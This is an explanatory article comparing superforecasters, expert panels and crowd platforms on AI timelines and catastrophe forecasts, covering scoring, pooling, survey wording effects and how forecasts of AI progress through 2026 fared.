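# Forecaster crowds and expert panels on AI timelines and catastrophic risk

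## Who is asked, and how their answers become one forecast

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) concern when machines will match or outdo people across most kinds of work, or how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. Nobody can look up the answers, so anyone who needs a figure has to rely on human judgement. It comes from forecasters, who have predicted other events well or simply like predicting, and from researchers and professionals who know AI. Several organisations now collect large numbers of these judgements and combine each set into a single figure.

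In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. According to its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, while the median among forecasters with a record of accuracy was 9%. Which group a reader should believe more depends a good deal on how the organisers picked the participants and combined their answers.

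Forecasting skill and domain expertise are separate properties. Forecasting skill means giving high probabilities to things that then happen and low ones to things that don't, and it can only be established by scoring forecasts against outcomes. A *superforecaster* is someone who showed high accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within about a year. A *domain expert* is someone chosen for knowledge of the subject, here usually AI, regardless of forecasting record. One person can be both. A superforecaster may know a lot about machine learning, and an AI researcher may be an excellent forecaster whose accuracy nobody has measured.

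### Where superforecasters come from

In the 1980s Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the Cold War disagreed about nearly everything, and he began collecting their predictions and waiting to see whether they came true. Most people remember the resulting book, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), as showing that the specialists barely beat dart-throwing chimps, and Harford (2026) sums it up the same way in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

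The main experiment in Tetlock's 2005 book compared experts with PhDs in the area against experts with PhDs in some other area, according to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022), a review for the consultancy Arb Research. Tetlock calls the outsiders "dilettantes", a word he defines only in the last appendix. Both groups were far more accurate than undergraduates. The book is therefore evidence that, among people with PhDs, specialising in the area adds little to accuracy. It does not show that talented amateurs match experts, though people often read it that way. The book included no skilled amateurs, because nobody had identified any in 2005.

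According to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, IARPA, the research wing of the US intelligence community, sponsored a forecasting programme called ACE from 2011 to 2015. Five university and industry teams competed to produce the most accurate forecasts of world events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and tested training, teamwork and various ways of combining answers. A season lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) note that the project picked its superforecasters solely by their performance rank at the end of the season.

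The cut-off for superforecasters was the top 2% in a given year. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company Good Judgment Inc. also promotes people who do very well on its public website. The paper cites work showing that the original superforecasters stayed accurate over several years, which they would not have done if they had merely been lucky.

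The Forecasting Research Institute keeps an accuracy index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 50. Harford reports that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and the ordinary human forecaster 62.8. Superforecasters do better, but their typical score is still much closer to 50 than to 100.

### Scoring a forecast, and pooling many

The usual measure of accuracy in this field is the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the questions a person answered, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25. Squaring penalises confident mistakes heavily, so 90% on something that never happens scores 0.81. The score also encourages honesty, because someone who believes the probability is 70% gets the best expected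 score by saying 70%.

Now suppose three people forecast the same event at 90%, 60% and 20%.

| | Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Forecaster B | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Forecaster C | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Average of the three scores | | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Median forecast | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Whatever the outcome, the median does better than a member picked at random. One of the three members always beats it, but nobody knows beforehand which one, and it may be a different member on the next question.

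The squared error of the mean forecast can't exceed the members' average squared error, because it equals that average minus the variance of their forecasts. Here the mean is about 57%, and if the event happens its squared error is 0.19, which is 0.27 minus a variance of 0.08. Averaging removes the part of the error that comes from forecasters disagreeing with one another. The median has no such guarantee, though one extreme forecast can't move it far, and Murphy and colleagues report that a simple median works quite well across many settings.

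The median can score worse than the average member when most of the group errs in the same direction, and adding more people who share the error doesn't help. If two of the three had said 10% and the third 90%, and the event had happened, the median would have scored 0.81 and the average member 0.54.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that taking the median forecast in the 2022 tournament improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual participants. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, so the median forecast of the least accurate group would probably be more accurate than a typical individual forecast from the most accurate group.

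### The 30% claim

The best-known evidence that superforecasters beat experts is a comparison that David Ignatius reported in the *Washington Post* on 1 November 2013. He wrote that the top forecasters in IARPA's programme had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret material. The claim spread widely, usually as "superforecasters beat the CIA".

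The study cited for this is an unpublished paper by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and colleagues. They compared two sets of forecasts on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market, where participants trade on outcomes and the price is read as the group's probability. The Good Judgment Project's forecasts came from its best pooling algorithm, which took recent forecasts from a selection of participants and gave more weight to people with a good record, relevant expertise and a promising psychological profile. The algorithm then moved the result closer to 0 or 1, because each forecaster has only part of the available information and their average tends to be too close to 0.5. Its forecasts were 34.7% more accurate than the market's.

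But the Good Judgment Project also ran its own prediction market, and Leech and Yagudin point out that it did about as well as the analysts' market. Most of the project's advantage appeared when the algorithm, rather than the market, combined forecasts from roughly the same people. A plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the intelligence community. Leech and Yagudin conclude, with 85% confidence, that the better pooling method explains part of the gap. They can't say how much, because nobody ran the algorithm on the analysts' forecasts.

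There are other holes in the comparison:

- Goldstein's team singled out the winning algorithm after the results were in. They replied that several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it.
- The pool wasn't made up of superforecasters. It mixed thousands of ordinary volunteers with a few dozen of them, and Good Judgment has confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only pool.
- It isn't clear that the analysts count as domain experts. Christian Ruhl, commenting on Leech and Yagudin's review, noted that analysts specialise and that the questions ranged widely, so an expert on the Horn of Africa may have been guessing at the price of the rouble.

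In Good Judgment's own account, *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler write that the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst in the study. They also don't know where Ignatius got the 30%. Fewer than a fifth of Goldstein's 139 questions had closed when his column appeared. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from the following year, when a market made up only of superforecasters was not significantly more or less accurate than the algorithm. This makes it plausible that a superforecaster market would have beaten the analysts' market the year before, but the evidence is not much stronger than that, because the two comparisons used different questions in different years.

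Beyond this one study, Leech and Yagudin found surprisingly few comparisons of skilled generalists with experts. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one, an unpublished extension of work by Sell and colleagues, compared a pooled crowd of forecasters with a pooled crowd of experts, and the forecasters did around 3% better. These results are consistent with the finding, which Leech and Yagudin accept, that some people forecast much better than others, but they don't justify a general presumption that such people beat those who know the subject. For machine learning, Leech and Yagudin lean towards the experts, with only 40% confidence, because the field may be technical enough that competent practitioners who enjoy forecasting would do better than generalists.

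A fair comparison between experts and forecasters uses pooled forecasts from both groups, made on the same questions at the same time and combined by the same method. It is not fair to compare a website's crowd forecast with one famous researcher's, or an expert panel's median with one superforecaster's opinion.

### Four sources of pooled forecasts

**Metaculus** is a forecasting website that anyone can join. Users choose which questions to forecast rather than being sampled, so the crowd may differ a lot from one question to the next, and it can include both AI researchers and hobbyists. For most questions, the reward is points and a reputation on the site. Metaculus combines users' individual forecasts on a question into a single *community prediction*, which is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

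*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best* used Metaculus data to compare small groups of top-ranked users with everybody else. It suggests that somebody who must choose between a large crowd and a few accomplished forecasters should "maybe consider the crowd". The size of the crowd doesn't seem to matter much, though. A comment on the analysis reports a correlation of only −0.08 between the number of forecasters on a question and its Brier score.

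**The AI Impacts survey**, formally the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, polls people who publish AI research. The research group AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, Katja Grace's team wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading venues, around 20,000 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 of them. Respondents got $50 each for taking part, with no bonus for accuracy. Grace and colleagues warn that these people are experts in AI research, "not AI forecasting".

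Its timeline figures come from a more elaborate pooling method than taking a median. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, in one of two question formats, and the choice of format matters a great deal. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through each person's three points and then average the curves. The headline year is the one in which the average curve reaches 50%, which may differ from the year the median respondent would name. Murphy and colleagues use a similar mixture to show the spread of opinion in their own panel, but caution that averaging well-calibrated distributions in this way gives a miscalibrated one.

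The survey is often criticized for its 15% response rate, because if researchers who worry about AI were more likely to reply, the results would overstate the field's concern. Grace responded to this criticism in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, so few people quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also gave the same median risk as everyone else. This is the strongest of the three points, because such people are unlikely to have taken part out of alarm.

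Some groups were still underrepresented. Women replied at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate and expected human-level machines sooner. Grace's checks make it hard to believe that a worried minority produced the results, although they don't show what the 85% who didn't reply think.

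**The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT)**, the 2022 tournament mentioned above, ran from June to October and put 172 questions to 169 people, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only 32 of the experts worked on AI. The rest specialised in biological, nuclear or climate risks, or in long-run risks generally. The Forecasting Research Institute found the experts by writing to organisations, university departments and company labs and by advertising on blogs and Twitter, then screened the volunteers by publications and work history. The recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, where they could earn money by persuading others. The organisers report each group's median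 forecast.

XPT's experts and superforecasters answered the same questions under the same rules, so comparing their forecasts is much fairer than comparing a Metaculus figure with an AI Impacts figure. Its weakness is the makeup of the expert group. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruism, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI catastrophe is common in that movement. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The expert median therefore reflects a small group of people willing to spend months debating catastrophic risks, and it shouldn't be taken as the view of AI researchers at large.

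**The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP)**, which the same institute began in June 2025, is meant to fix this. Murphy and colleagues listed about 4,000 prominent computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, and 280 of them completed at least one survey. Referrals and other invitations brought the number of experts to 339. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. About once a month, they all receive five or six questions with written rules for deciding the answer. Experts get about $167 per survey and superforecasters about $83, plus prizes for accuracy. For most questions, the published forecast is the group's median.

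People with ties to effective altruism were again overrepresented, making up 28% of the experts who replied but 14% of those invited. Staff of leading AI labs were underrepresented, at 8% of those who replied and 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the original list, and the main results hardly changed. But reweighting can't correct for differences in effort between experts and superforecasters. The median superforecaster spends 90 minutes on each survey and the median expert 44, so a difference between the two groups' median forecasts may partly reflect how long people thought about the question.

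## What each group says about when AGI will arrive

AI that can do most of what people can do is usually called *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), but the term has no agreed definition. Each organisation writes its own, so a forecast date makes sense only alongside the definition it uses.

LEAP's panel forecast when AGI will arrive in its eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming AGI comes before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

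The AI Impacts survey has a harder target, *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which means that unaided machines can do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents forecast when such machines will be feasible, even if no one has adopted them, and assume that science continues without major disruption. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047.

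That date had barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) gave 2061 for the 2016 survey and a preliminary 2059 for the 2022 survey. The final 2022 figure was 2060, so the fall to 2047 came between two surveys about a year apart. ChatGPT was released in that interval.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in late 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. In April 2026, the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still gave 2047 as the most recent estimate from a large expert survey. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the new answers as "sooner than we thought". Some of them already look far too late. The median respondent expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, according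 to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 and that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

Metaculus users expect AGI much sooner than either panel. Todd's *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts for the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives the community prediction in February 2026 as a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. In 2020 the median was about 50 years away. It has fallen since then, although the 25% and 50% dates both moved two years later over the year to February 2026. Metaculus defines AGI by four conditions, one of which involves general robotic abilities.

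The oldest forecasts here come from XPT in 2022, before ChatGPT. The median superforecaster gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2030, and the median expert gave it 9%. Using Metaculus's definition of AGI, the median forecast among 33 of the superforecasters was a 25% chance by about 2048.

| Who | When | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | AGI on Metaculus's definition | 25% by 2048 |
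| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | AI that meets four conditions, including robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as LEAP experts | 2047, if before 2100 |

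Differences in definition don't explain the order of these dates. HLMI includes physical work and must cost less than human workers, so it should arrive later than LEAP's AGI. But researchers surveyed in 2023 put HLMI three years earlier than the date LEAP's experts gave in 2026 for AGI, the easier target. Metaculus's definition includes robotics, yet its users forecast 2033.

Todd suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually keen on AI. He also thinks Metaculus's definition of AGI is too strict in requiring robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI and so could delay the date. He considers the definition too lax in other respects, because it leaves out long projects and new scientific ideas, and a system could meet it while being unable to do most remote jobs.

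### Have superforecasters caught up with the experts?

In 2022 the experts gave AGI by 2030 nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. By spring 2026 the gap had nearly closed. Both groups in LEAP gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and the superforecasters' median year was now slightly earlier than the experts'.

The two surveys are hard to compare. XPT's figures are probabilities for a date eight years ahead, while LEAP's are arrival years more than two decades ahead. Two groups can disagree about the chance of a very early arrival and still agree about the median arrival year. LEAP also recruited experts far more widely than XPT had, so its experts were different people. If they were less likely to expect AGI soon, the expert median could have moved closer to the superforecasters' without anybody changing their mind.

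Better evidence comes from a question that 264 of LEAP's experts and superforecasters answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. They forecast AI's impact in 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the difference between them halved in about nine months. Because the same people answered both times, this reflects superforecasters moving towards the experts, at least on how much AI will matter, rather than changes in the panel's membership.

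### All tasks, or all occupations?

Some respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey answered a second version of its main question, forecasting *full automation of labour* (FAOL) instead of HLMI. FAOL arrives once it is possible to build machines that do any given job better and more cheaply than people.

An occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every job, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. But the survey's 50% date for FAOL was 2116, 69 years after its 50% date for HLMI. In the 2022 survey, the FAOL date was 2164.

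The FAOL question was about whether machines *could* be built, not whether they would be put to work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the answers by suggesting that people expect a long delay between the two, and describes full automation as needing economic deployment as well as capability. If respondents had adoption in mind, they were answering a different question from the one they were asked.

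Todd also suggests that respondents may have pictured a few jobs, such as the priesthood, in which people would go on working even if machines were better at every task, or that they may not have thought very carefully. Other answers in the survey give some support to the second explanation. The median estimate was a 10% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043, while the median for HLMI by the same year was 30%, even though HLMI would have to do everything an AI researcher does.

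The survey also asked the question in two forms. Half the respondents received a probability (10%, 50% or 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to become that likely. The other half received a number of years and estimated the probability of reaching the milestone by then. Someone with a settled view should give matching answers to both forms.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the raw answers and found that they differed depending on whether people were asked for a year or a probability. Among people who named a year, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years. Among people who named a probability, the median was only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. This change of wording alone moves the date from about 2043 to 2063.

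His figures can be put on a common footing by taking the median respondent's chance that machines will be able to do all human work within 20 years:

| | Respondents named a year | Respondents named a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 50% | 30% |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | less than 10% | 2% |

The bottom-left figure is a bound because the median respondent to that question did not expect even a 10% chance until 40 years out. The survey's respondents gave full automation by 2043 either an even chance or a remote one, depending on how the question was worded.

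The effect also appears in forecasts about specific jobs. The median respondent asked for a probability gave a 50% chance that the job of retail salesperson would be automated by 2043. Among those asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. Asking for a year may lead people to assume the event will happen, while asking for a probability may remind them that it might not. The survey results don't settle whether this is the reason.

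### One curve from inconsistent answers

Adamczewski's own summary combines the task and occupation questions, weighted equally, into a single forecast. It gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

Adamczewski also made two technical changes. Grace and colleagues fitted gamma curves, which have only two adjustable parameters and so can't in general pass through a respondent's three points. Some of their curves barely reflected one of the three. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match all three, but this hardly changed the combined result.

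His other change was to take the median of the individual curves instead of the mean, which Grace and colleagues had used. This change matters more because the answers were so lopsided. For full automation by 2040 or 2060, a large majority gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones, which pulled the mean well above the median. For 2080, the answers clustered near 0 and near 1. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice. He picked it because it gives the same curve whether one pools the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability.

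Combining the questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) at least stops people from choosing whichever date suits them. Adamczewski found that other writers had reported the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date, so most readers have heard only the earlier one. Grace warned about this in 2022, when she called her own HLMI figure biased because it left out the FAOL answers. But the combined date, 2073, is a compromise between contradictory answers and shouldn't be read as what researchers really believe. There is no particular reason for the truth to lie in the middle.

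For that reason, his advice on presentation may be more useful than his median. He would report a range, such as 2048 to 2103, and the spread of opinion instead of a single year. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%, and a summary such as "Experts expect it in 2047" hides nearly all of that disagreement.

### What LEAP's 2050 means

LEAP's panelists first gave the probability that AGI would arrive before 2100, and the median expert said 80%. They then forecast when it would arrive, assuming it did so before 2100. The expert medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

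To get the plain chance of AGI by some year, multiply the two parts:

- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

The unconditional chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5%. A straight line between the 2050 and 2065 estimates puts that at about 2057 or 2058. A headline that says experts expect AGI by 2050 omits the condition, which makes the date seven or eight years too early.

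This is approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the products. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 30%. Assuming it arrives by then, they put the chance of it arriving by 2050 at 80%, 30% and 50%, in the same order. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But their overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 76%, 24% and 15%, with a median of 24%. The true figure for LEAP depends on which answers came from the same expert.

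Another complication is that the answers mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel's future opinions. Panelists forecast whether, and when, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. This gives the institute a way to settle the question, but agreement could come years after the system does. The definition covers every non-physical occupation, so a sceptic could withhold agreement for a long time by pointing to one job that AI still does badly. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 and five years of argument about it should answer 2045. Agreement could also come too early, if an impressive system persuades the panel before meeting the definition.

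### A vote share reported as a probability

The institute itself has made a mistake with this kind of question. In LEAP's first survey, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. In November 2025 the institute announced that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

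The experts had predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality, not the probability of each scenario. Critics, including a writer known as titotal, pointed out the difference. A candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote might have an 80% or 90% chance of winning.

Experts with very different beliefs can give the same answer. One may be sure that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Another may see a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel calls it rapid, and expect nobody to call it rapid otherwise. Both could answer 23%, so readers can't tell from the average which belief it reflects.

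One of the report's authors at first defended the presentation. Asking people to predict what others will say is an established technique, and it let the institute reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer. But by early December 2025, the institute had reworded both the report and its announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that progress best matches the rapid scenario. The eighth survey's question about AGI avoids this mistake, since panelists gave a probability that a majority would agree.

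### Comparing groups when the wording differs

LEAP's experts and superforecasters differ by three years in their median date for AGI. In the AI Impacts survey, asking about "every occupation" instead of "every task" changes the median date by 69 years. The choice of group can matter more than the LEAP figures suggest. In 2023 Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters who had studied AI closely, gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. XPT's superforecasters, using the same definition, had earlier given a 25% chance by about 2048. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and probably accounts for some of this gap of nearly two decades, which is still much smaller than the gap between tasks and occupations.

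In his review for 80,000 Hours, Todd concludes that none of the groups' forecasts "seem especially reliable". AI researchers know the technology but may have no talent for forecasting, and their answers contradict one another. The forecasters earned their reputations on near-term events, and their skill may not carry over to something new and possibly decades away. Todd still gives every group some weight, but he concludes only that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, though many informed people reject it.

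When a Metaculus date for AGI is 10 or 20 years earlier than a date from a survey of researchers, the gap could come entirely from differences in how the questions were worded. LEAP gave forecasters and experts the same question in 2026, and they hardly disagreed.

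## Who has been more accurate about AI progress

In 2022, superforecasters and AI experts disagreed sharply about how fast AI would improve, though by 2026 they gave similar dates for AGI. Some of the 2022 disagreements can now be settled. By mid-2025, 38 of XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes, and that September the Forecasting Research Institute published a comparison of the forecasts with the outcomes.

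Four of the outcomes measured AI progress. Three were scores on *benchmarks*, standard tests for comparing AI systems. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

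| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress than they got. The experts were less wrong all four times.

### How much the four results are worth

The last column gives *likelihood ratios*, which measure how far a result should shift trust from one forecaster to another. Someone who trusted both groups equally before seeing the MATH score should favour the experts by 2.3 to 1 afterwards. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to 1, which would be nearly decisive if it were valid to combine them this way.

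But multiplying the probabilities treats the four results as independent, as if a superforecaster who learned that AI had done far better than expected on MATH would have left the other three forecasts unchanged. A sensible forecaster would have raised them, because the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four results. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and multiplying the experts' gives 1 in 500, but neither group believed the chance was that low.

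The opposite extreme is to assume that AI could win Olympiad gold only if it also got the three benchmark scores. The chance of all four results is then the chance of the gold medal, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts, a ratio of 3.7. Nobody asked the participants how closely they thought the results were linked, so the right ratio is uncertain, but it is probably much nearer to 4 than to 65. That is a real advantage for the experts, about as large as one surprising result would give them.

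### Knowledge of AI, or a habit of expecting fast change?

XPT's questions on climate technology give some reason to doubt that the experts led on AI because they understood it better. Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

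Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly will forecast AI well and hydrogen badly, and XPT's experts fit that pattern. They may also have included specialists who were each too optimistic about their own field, in which case the AI specialists happened to work in the one that advanced quickly. Two climate questions can't establish either explanation, and they are probably no more independent of each other than the AI questions were. But they make it hard to attribute the experts' entire lead on AI to their knowledge of it.

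Across all 38 questions, the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters, and the small gap between the most and least accurate groups was not statistically significant. Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Group medians were much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that they beat the no-change rule and none that they beat the trend rule.

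### LEAP's forecasts so far

XPT's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT existed, which partly excuses them for missing what followed. LEAP's panelists began forecasting in 2025, with much more evidence of rapid progress. Most of their questions are still open, but AI has already overtaken several of their forecasts, according to the institute's reports and Todd's October 2026 review.

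| What they forecast | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

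The programming result is weaker evidence than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, a score the median expert had expected five years later. A reader commented that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had between them already solved three, so the improvement was less than five years' worth of progress. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, possibly because the benchmark's problems change over time. The experts' forecast was too low on either figure.

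The forecasts were more clearly wrong about FrontierMath. Murphy and colleagues report that a substantial minority of the experts, 23%, expected a score of at least 90% by 2030, though not as early as 2026. The median member of the public expected a score of only 50% by 2030.

Todd made the same kind of mistake in his own LEAP forecasts and explains why. Benchmark scores tend to grow exponentially at first, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects about two more will guess far too low. Todd also didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast midway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster progress continued.

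These misses show only a small difference in accuracy between the two groups. Murphy and colleagues found that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed in LEAP's first three surveys, and that where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. That would make the experts slightly less wrong on questions where AI beat everyone's expectations.

In spring 2026 the order reversed on one important measure. The research organisation METR estimates AI's *time horizon*, the length of software task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Their forecasts for the end of 2026 were almost the same, at 3.5 and 3.4 hours. METR measured Anthropic's Mythos model at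 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. Todd had forecast about six hours by the end of 2026, and in October he thought that was on track. If he is right, both groups again underestimated progress, but this time the superforecasters were closer.

### Mathematics and virology

Nearly everyone failed to foresee what AI would do in mathematics in 2026. The AI Impacts survey gave an estimate of about 2054 for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions chosen in 2000. In August and September 2025, LEAP's panelists considered a slightly easier target, because substantial help from AI would also count. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% by December 2027. He writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven problems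 in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

In their written reasons for low forecasts, many panelists started from the fact that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven prize problems in 25 years. One mathematician contrasted the problems with the Olympiad, where gifted teenagers spend an afternoon on questions that known techniques can solve. Others doubted that language models could invent the new concepts a solution would need.

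Other panelists gave low figures partly because the prize rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award, so they thought an award in 2027 was nearly impossible, whatever AI could do. It would be unfair to count those figures entirely as misjudgements of AI.

Superforecasters, experts and the public gave much the same probabilities, so the result doesn't favour any group. LEAP's experts look better than the AI Impacts respondents. A straight line between the LEAP experts' 2030 and 2040 figures reaches 50% in about 2037 or 2038, well before 2054. But they had an easier target, and they answered just after AI had won Olympiad gold. The gap may be due more to newer information than to any difference in judgement.

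In a study of the biological risks from language models, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, superforecasters and biology experts also expected AI to reach a particular level of skill in virology years later than it did. The biology experts were not necessarily experts in AI, and knowing how hard a task is for people may not help much in judging when AI will be able to do it.

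### Todd's ranking

Todd's review ranks the groups by how well they predicted AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public come last because they underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd thinks a forecaster would have done fairly well by assuming that whatever these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

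Todd has a stake in this ranking. He joined LEAP's panel in August 2025, five months after publishing an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of falling for company hype, but he concludes in his review that he was too cautious. To his credit, he reports his own misses in detail. Of the five formal forecasts he scores, three fell within the range he gave and two were much too slow.

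A more serious difficulty is that the ranking covers a single period of unusually fast progress. The people who expected the fastest progress will rank highest over such a period, whether they had good reasons or always expect fast progress. The order might be quite different after 18 slow months. Company leaders also rarely attach probabilities to their predictions, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them to compare with a superforecaster's.

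Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.
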